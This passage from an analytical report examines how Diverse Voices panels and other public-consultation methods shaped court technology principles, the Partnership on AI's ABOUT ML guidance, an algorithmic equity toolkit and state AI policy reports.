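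The rural panelists drew on their experience at work. One described a trial at which the judge ordered an assistant to put away the phone she was using for legal research, although judges had not objected when the panelists used a laptop for the same purpose. The panel therefore wanted the principles to call for training people in the justice system on when they could use technology. Panelists also argued that technology could help limit human bias, whereas the draft principles addressed the risk that it would create unfairness.

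However, all three panelists worked in or around the law, like the legal professionals on another panel. When lawyers and a legal assistant defend the human side of the courts, they are partly defending their own work. They may well be right, but a farm worker with no lawyer and a two-hour drive to the courthouse might prefer a video hearing. The method's rules allow this panel because its members lived or worked in rural communities, but the facilitators heard about rural people's experience of the courts mainly from people who work in the courts.

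The committee made many substantive changes besides the two new principles, and the state Supreme Court adopted the revised version. The original principles had already been through a much larger consultation, so the project is good evidence that a few late panels can still add something. It is weaker evidence that the earlier consultation failed, because courts and their technology had changed a great deal since then.

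### Why some authors acted

The committee that revised the court principles wanted help and was ready to change its text. The augmented reality authors had an even stronger reason to respond, because several belonged to the lab developing the method. Smith was willing to take part, but he had no stake in the method's success and had his own argument to protect.

The panels also asked for different kinds of change. The augmented reality authors could widen a definition and swap one example for another without contradicting themselves. Their recommendations were deliberately "conditional", meaning they favoured no particular policy, so a panel had few proposals to oppose. The court committee could add two principles to its list and keep the rest. To satisfy the low-income panel, Smith would have had to withdraw or soften measures central to his strategy.

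That difference probably explains much but not all of the outcome, because Smith also left out the youth panel's suggestions, which would have been easy to add. Three documents are too few to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the author's relationship with the lab. A better test would give panel comments to several outside authors whose documents make firm recommendations, and record which comments each used.

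### Effects beyond the text

Comparing drafts cannot show why an author changed the wording. For the augmented reality paper, the evidence about the reasons is fairly good, because Calo could name the conversation behind the new definition and the example that the authors dropped. For the court principles, the evidence rests on the accounts of Magassa, Friedman and their lab, and the committee might have added something on language access anyway.

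According to the Tech Policy Lab, one of its co-directors drew on the augmented reality paper's recommendations when testifying before a US Senate committee. The lab does not report that the new definition entered any law or protected a blind person from a ban.

The court principles are closer to practice, since they guide what courts buy and how they use it. In the Court Recovery Task Force's *Re-Imagining Our Courts*, a report on how Washington's courts adapted to the COVID-19 pandemic, Chief Justice Steven González wrote that the judicial branch and its partners had worked "with the Technology Principles in focus". He also welcomed new ways to reduce how often lawyers and litigants have to go to court. Fewer trips could greatly help rural residents, but could also reduce the personal contact that the rural panel wanted to preserve. To find out whether the human touch principle made a difference,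 researchers would have to look at what individual courts did after it was adopted and ask court users whether they felt heard.

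## Diverse Voices applied to AI documents and tools

In 2019, Diverse Voices panels reviewed two AI projects: guidance for organisations that build machine learning systems, and a toolkit for people who want to question the systems their government uses. Both teams revised their work afterwards. The toolkit's designers also worked with community organisations from an early stage, so their project allows a comparison between early and late advice.

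### ABOUT ML

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. In spring 2019 it launched ABOUT ML, which encourages organisations to document their machine learning systems, for example by recording where the data came from and how developers tested them. The first draft, released that year, drew recommendations from existing research and was meant to start a discussion, according to the Partnership on AI's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Through Documentation*.

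According to the Partnership on AI's *Methods for Inclusion*, researchers behind some of that work urged the coalition to look beyond the "usual suspects" and learn from communities that machine learning affects. The coalition turned to the Tech Policy Lab, which was already a member. The lab had ties to the text it was reviewing, because the draft drew on data statements, which Friedman had helped devise, and the Partnership credits Magassa with helping to shape the project's aims.

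The three panels met in Seattle in late 2019 and had 15 members. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* describes who they were:

| Panel | How the lab defined the group | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users | People who use or might use machine learning at work but have no engineering expertise in it | A rideshare driver, a medical student and an office administrator |
| Low-income communities | People with a household income below twice the federal poverty threshold | Five members of the group and two people who served it professionally |
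| Procurement | People who help an organisation choose and buy technology | Three from the public sector and two with experience in non-profits |

Procurement staff are an unusual choice for a method that favours groups facing serious harm. But they have power the other panelists lack, because a city or library can refuse to buy a system that comes without documentation.

The recruitment email in the Partnership on AI's *Appendix B* offered procurement panelists $200 for a two-hour meeting and two to four hours of reading. That is $33 to $50 an hour, compared with about $25 for the automated driving panels. Panelists also received a second email with questions to consider as they read, including some that invited criticism, such as "What is wrong with the document?", and a request for stories that would illustrate their points.

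The version released in 2021 reflects two of the panels' concerns. One was that the text was hard for non-specialists to follow. The Partnership on AI added coral-coloured boxes that explain concepts in less academic language, and it credits a Diverse Voices panel with the idea. The other concern appears in a new passage, which reports that "representatives of the procurement role", presumably the panelists, wanted developers to share test results when they bid for a contract, so that buyers could check whether a model was useful.

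The coral boxes make the recommendations easier to understand without changing them, whereas the procurement point affects what a developer should disclose. The boxes may not even reach their intended readers, because the document's reading plan recommends them to more experienced users. It directs lay users and members of low-income communities to a different set of boxes, which contain definitions.

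Other changes are hard to trace to the panels, because the 2021 version also drew on public comments and a working session with member organisations. The coalition tried to protect the panelists' advice. Under the rules in the Partnership on AI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*, panel feedback would be the last set of edits before a release, and public comment would close for several months in the meantime. However, a steering committee of experts from member organisations met in April 2021 to refine the text and had the final vote.

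The committee also decided that the guidance should first help staff hold their own organisations to account, then extend this to outsiders, and finally make documentation an industry norm. Someone on a low income who has been refused credit by an algorithm might prefer to start with public disclosure. A panel could have said so, but the draft it received already followed the committee's sequence.

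The Partnership thought the method had produced meaningful insights, including possible harms and uses that nobody had considered. But it found the process expensive and slow, and not always suitable for every stage of research, design and development. Its most serious reservation was that the facilitators could not guarantee that a final product would reflect what panelists said.

The Partnership on AI said in *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* that it would use Diverse Voices "on a regular basis". After the first round, it also set up a research project to look for other methods in fields such as urban planning, public health and community organising.

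### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

The second project began with a gap in a Seattle law. Since 2017, the law has required the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies, report on the effects of each one and invite public comment. Katell, Young and colleagues (2019) studied how the law worked and report in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* that city staff did not regard any technology on the list as algorithmic, although several used machine learning.

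Number plate readers show how this can happen. A reader looks like a camera, but its software turns the image into text and checks it against lists of wanted vehicles. Katell, Young and colleagues point out in *A Toolkit for Algorithmic Equity and Community Empowerment* that some readers do not register which state issued a plate, so they could mistake an Arizona driver for a Pennsylvania driver with a similar number. A resident who thinks of the device as a camera might ask how long the city keeps the pictures, but not how often the software is wrong.

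Young led the work with Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, in partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington. Two other civil rights organisations joined them: Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Friedman did not co-write any of the project's papers. The toolkit therefore shows that Young, who helped develop the method, could use it without Friedman, but not that newcomers could.

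Krafft, Young and colleagues, in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, present the finished version. It has four main parts:

- a definition of AI for use in policy debates
- a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits the definition
- a fill-in-the-blank worksheet for breaking a system down into its components
- a list of questions to put to vendors, policymakers and government agencies

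An earlier version included an online demonstration that used photographs of celebrities to show how facial recognition makes mistakes. The UW eScience Institute, which supported the project, acknowledged the risk that people might conclude a more accurate system would be acceptable. The team thought there was reason to distrust the technology even if it worked perfectly, and the designers added case studies and statements from community partners to make that point.

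The three panels met in August 2019 and brought together activists for racial and social justice, for immigrants' rights, and for formerly incarcerated people. The team paid the panelists and asked them which parts of the draft were most and least useful. Panelists identified several barriers to using the toolkit. The designers shortened it so that people could use it in the field, and focused it more on the harm algorithms can do.

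### What the partners changed before the panels met

In January 2019, the team was planning a toolkit for policymakers that included a checklist of warning signs. Diverse Voices panels would review the toolkit near the end of the project. In February, the researchers asked their community partners about this plan. The partners asked to be involved throughout, in addition to the panels, and the team redesigned the project around that request.

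The partners then changed much of the toolkit. In June, the ACLU persuaded the team to write for community organisers instead of officials. Discussions with members of the partner organisations led the designers to concentrate on the city's public comment period. In July, partners asked for less technical material, so the team put less emphasis on machine learning concepts and more on how people use a system. One new question was whether operators receive training on the system's accuracy.

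Changing the toolkit's audience affects every page, and it is much easier in June than in August. If the team had relied on the panels alone, activists would have seen a nearly finished toolkit for government employees. They could have objected that it was for the wrong people, but the designers would have had little time to start again. This supports Arnstein's warning about bringing people in late.

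The late panels were still useful because new readers found obstacles that remained in the draft after six months of work with partners. Partners who have already had a term explained may no longer notice that it is obscure. The project wasn't a controlled comparison, since the partners and panelists were different people and the partners had far more contact with the team. But it suggests that early partners are better placed to influence what a team makes, while late panels can test whether it works for others.

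Continuous involvement also has drawbacks. The UW eScience Institute reported that the team lacked time to meet every organisation in the wider coalition, so some communities had more influence than others. Community members and data scientists also disagreed, as the data scientists wanted precise descriptions of techniques, which overwhelmed many of the organisers. The panels brought in more people, but these were also activists, who may be more confident than their neighbours about questioning officials. The team wanted to publish the toolkit in several languages but couldn't find the money, which limits the toolkit's value to some of the immigrants whose advocates reviewed it.

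### Larger ways of consulting the public

Other approaches to public input on AI involve many more people or a longer relationship with them. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) uses online deliberation to write rules for how AI assistants should handle subjects such as medical advice. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) advises organisations on engaging the public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that interview people and then deliberate on their behalf.

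| Approach | Who speaks | How many | Cost | Can participants reject the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Voices | Members of selected groups and their advocates | 15 for ABOUT ML | About 240 facilitator hours for three panels, plus payments to panelists | They can object, but the author decides |
| Konya and colleagues | A representative sample of the US public | More than 1,500 for each policy | About $10,000 and two weeks | They answer open questions and vote on the result, but organisers choose the issue |
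| Partnership on AI's guidance | Users, the public and marginalised communities | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation | Depends on how early the organisation involves them |
| Anthis and colleagues | AI agents, after interviewing the people they represent | 746 people in the main study | A short interview per person, plus computing | Not in the main study, which fixed the options |

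A set of panels that collects detailed comments from 15 people may cost about as much as an online deliberation that collects brief responses from 1,500. If staff time costs $30 an hour and each panelist receives $200, the panels cost $10,200 in total.

The larger sample is better for finding out what the public will accept. In the process Konya and colleagues designed, participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Software looks for answers with support across demographic groups, and a language model turns them into draft rules, which experts and members of the public refine. Support for the final rules was 75 to 81 per cent among all participants and at least 70 per cent in every demographic group the researchers measured.

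One of their examples shows how this differs from counting votes. They asked how an AI should answer questions about vaccines when doctors disagree, and two answers each had 55 per cent support overall. Support for the answer that involved referring people to the US public health agency fell to 46 per cent among the youngest participants. Explaining the arguments on each side had at least 51 per cent support in every age, gender and religious group shown, so a ranking based on each answer's least favourable group would put it ahead.

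This procedure could miss the kind of problem Diverse Voices looks for. The blind panelist's objection to the definition of augmented reality mattered because most people would never have thought of it. In a survey of the general public, that comment would be one of thousands, and a voter who had never used assistive technology might not see its importance. Deliberation may help, since people can change their minds when they read an unfamiliar argument, but they would have to come across the argument first.

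*Practicing Inclusivity in AI Guidelines for Ethical Stakeholder Engagement*, the Partnership's newer guidance, addresses a different weakness: the lack of any lasting relationship after a single meeting. A task force of specialists from universities, civil society and industry spent a year on the guidelines, according to the Partnership on AI's *Practicing Inclusivity in AI STAKEHOLDER ENGAGEMENT POLICY IN ACTION*. The guidelines are mainly for commercial developers and focus on building trust with marginalised communities and the organisations that represent them. This could give people a say before anyone has written a draft, as the toolkit's partners had. The outcome depends heavily on why a company takes part. The common motives the Partnership lists include higher profits, customer loyalty and publicity, which it calls an "easy win" for companies that want a better public image.

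### Agents that speak for people

Anthis and colleagues want to involve people in far more decisions than those people have time for, including technical decisions and ones that depend on confidential information. In their study, each participant helped divide a budget for AI safety using three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

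The researchers calculate that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale the agents closed only about half the gap. The study did not include a discussion among several humans. When the researchers asked participants to imagine one, half preferred it and half preferred agents.

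The set-up is a bigger obstacle than the ratings for a group that disagrees with a policy's basic aim. Participants could divide each budget only among four fixed priorities, and they could not argue that the list was wrong. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers had first let agents write policies freely on behalf of simulated people, but the agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest opportunity. The low-income panel on automated driving, by contrast, was useful because its members did not agree with the draft.

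Agents also introduce new inequalities. In nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the final budget, as did agents that spoke later. One participant in the human study felt that their agent was "steamrolled", and 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. A facilitator could do this by holding panels first and then using agents to check later revisions against the panelists' comments, but someone would still need to ask the panelists whether the agents had interpreted their comments correctly.

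### Who is missing from state AI policy

A study by Migineishvili and colleagues shows how far official AI policy falls short of even a small panel. The researchers searched all 50 US states for AI committees, found them in 31, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine sectors, such as health and education, from zero (no mention) to two (substantial discussion).

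The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. On government services, they scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. On agriculture, they mentioned no risks. Many committees recommended involving more of the public, and Wisconsin's wrote that workers should "have a seat at the table". But industry and government had a more central role in most committees than labour or community groups. One of the three civic representatives who informed New Jersey's report was affiliated with a government body.

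The researchers also compared the reports with a database of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents. A third of the research documents discussed people losing control over their own decisions, compared with one of the 18 reports. Concentration of power appeared in 41 per cent of the research documents and 16 per cent of the reports. These gaps arise partly because the database consists of work written to catalogue risks.

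However, half the reports discussed systems that work less well for some groups, compared with 17 per cent of the research. Committees with few community members were therefore still aware of bias, but they tended to treat it as a fault in the training data, to be handled through risk assessments. They rarely considered whether a state should slow down or refuse to adopt a system. The absence of community groups may help explain this, but the researchers did not interview committee members, and they give a full breakdown of outside participants only for New Jersey.

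A Diverse Voices panel could challenge a sentence such as New Jersey's claim that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", but the committee could still leave its text unchanged, as Smith did. The researchers also recommend the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit. They propose both methods for future work and do not report a committee trying either.

### Participation and power

Critics of participatory AI doubt that better consultation would solve this problem. After its own panels, the Partnership on AI distinguished participation from inclusion. Participation means getting people involved, and organisations tend to measure it by counting them. Inclusion means that people who are usually left out help make the decision. By this standard, a deliberation with 1,500 participants is no more inclusive than a panel of three if the organiser is free to ignore both. Migineishvili and colleagues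 cite a related concern that public involvement in AI policy can become a show of social responsibility.

Advice without a vote can still change a decision, as it did with the court principles. Konya and colleagues propose measuring public support for the final text, so that a government or company that rejects it has to do so openly. Neither advice nor measured support gives participants any power over an organisation that doesn't mind being seen to ignore them.

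Krafft and colleagues observe that most tools for responsible AI are meant for use inside technology companies, where the public cannot see what happens. Their toolkit is instead for people outside, who can use it to question vendors and officials, including those who have not asked for advice. It works best where officials have to respond. Seattle's law gives residents a list of technologies to ask about and a period in which to comment, and the city council reviews reports on each technology before deciding whether to approve it. Activists in a city without such a law could ask the same questions, but they would first have to find out what technologies their government was using.
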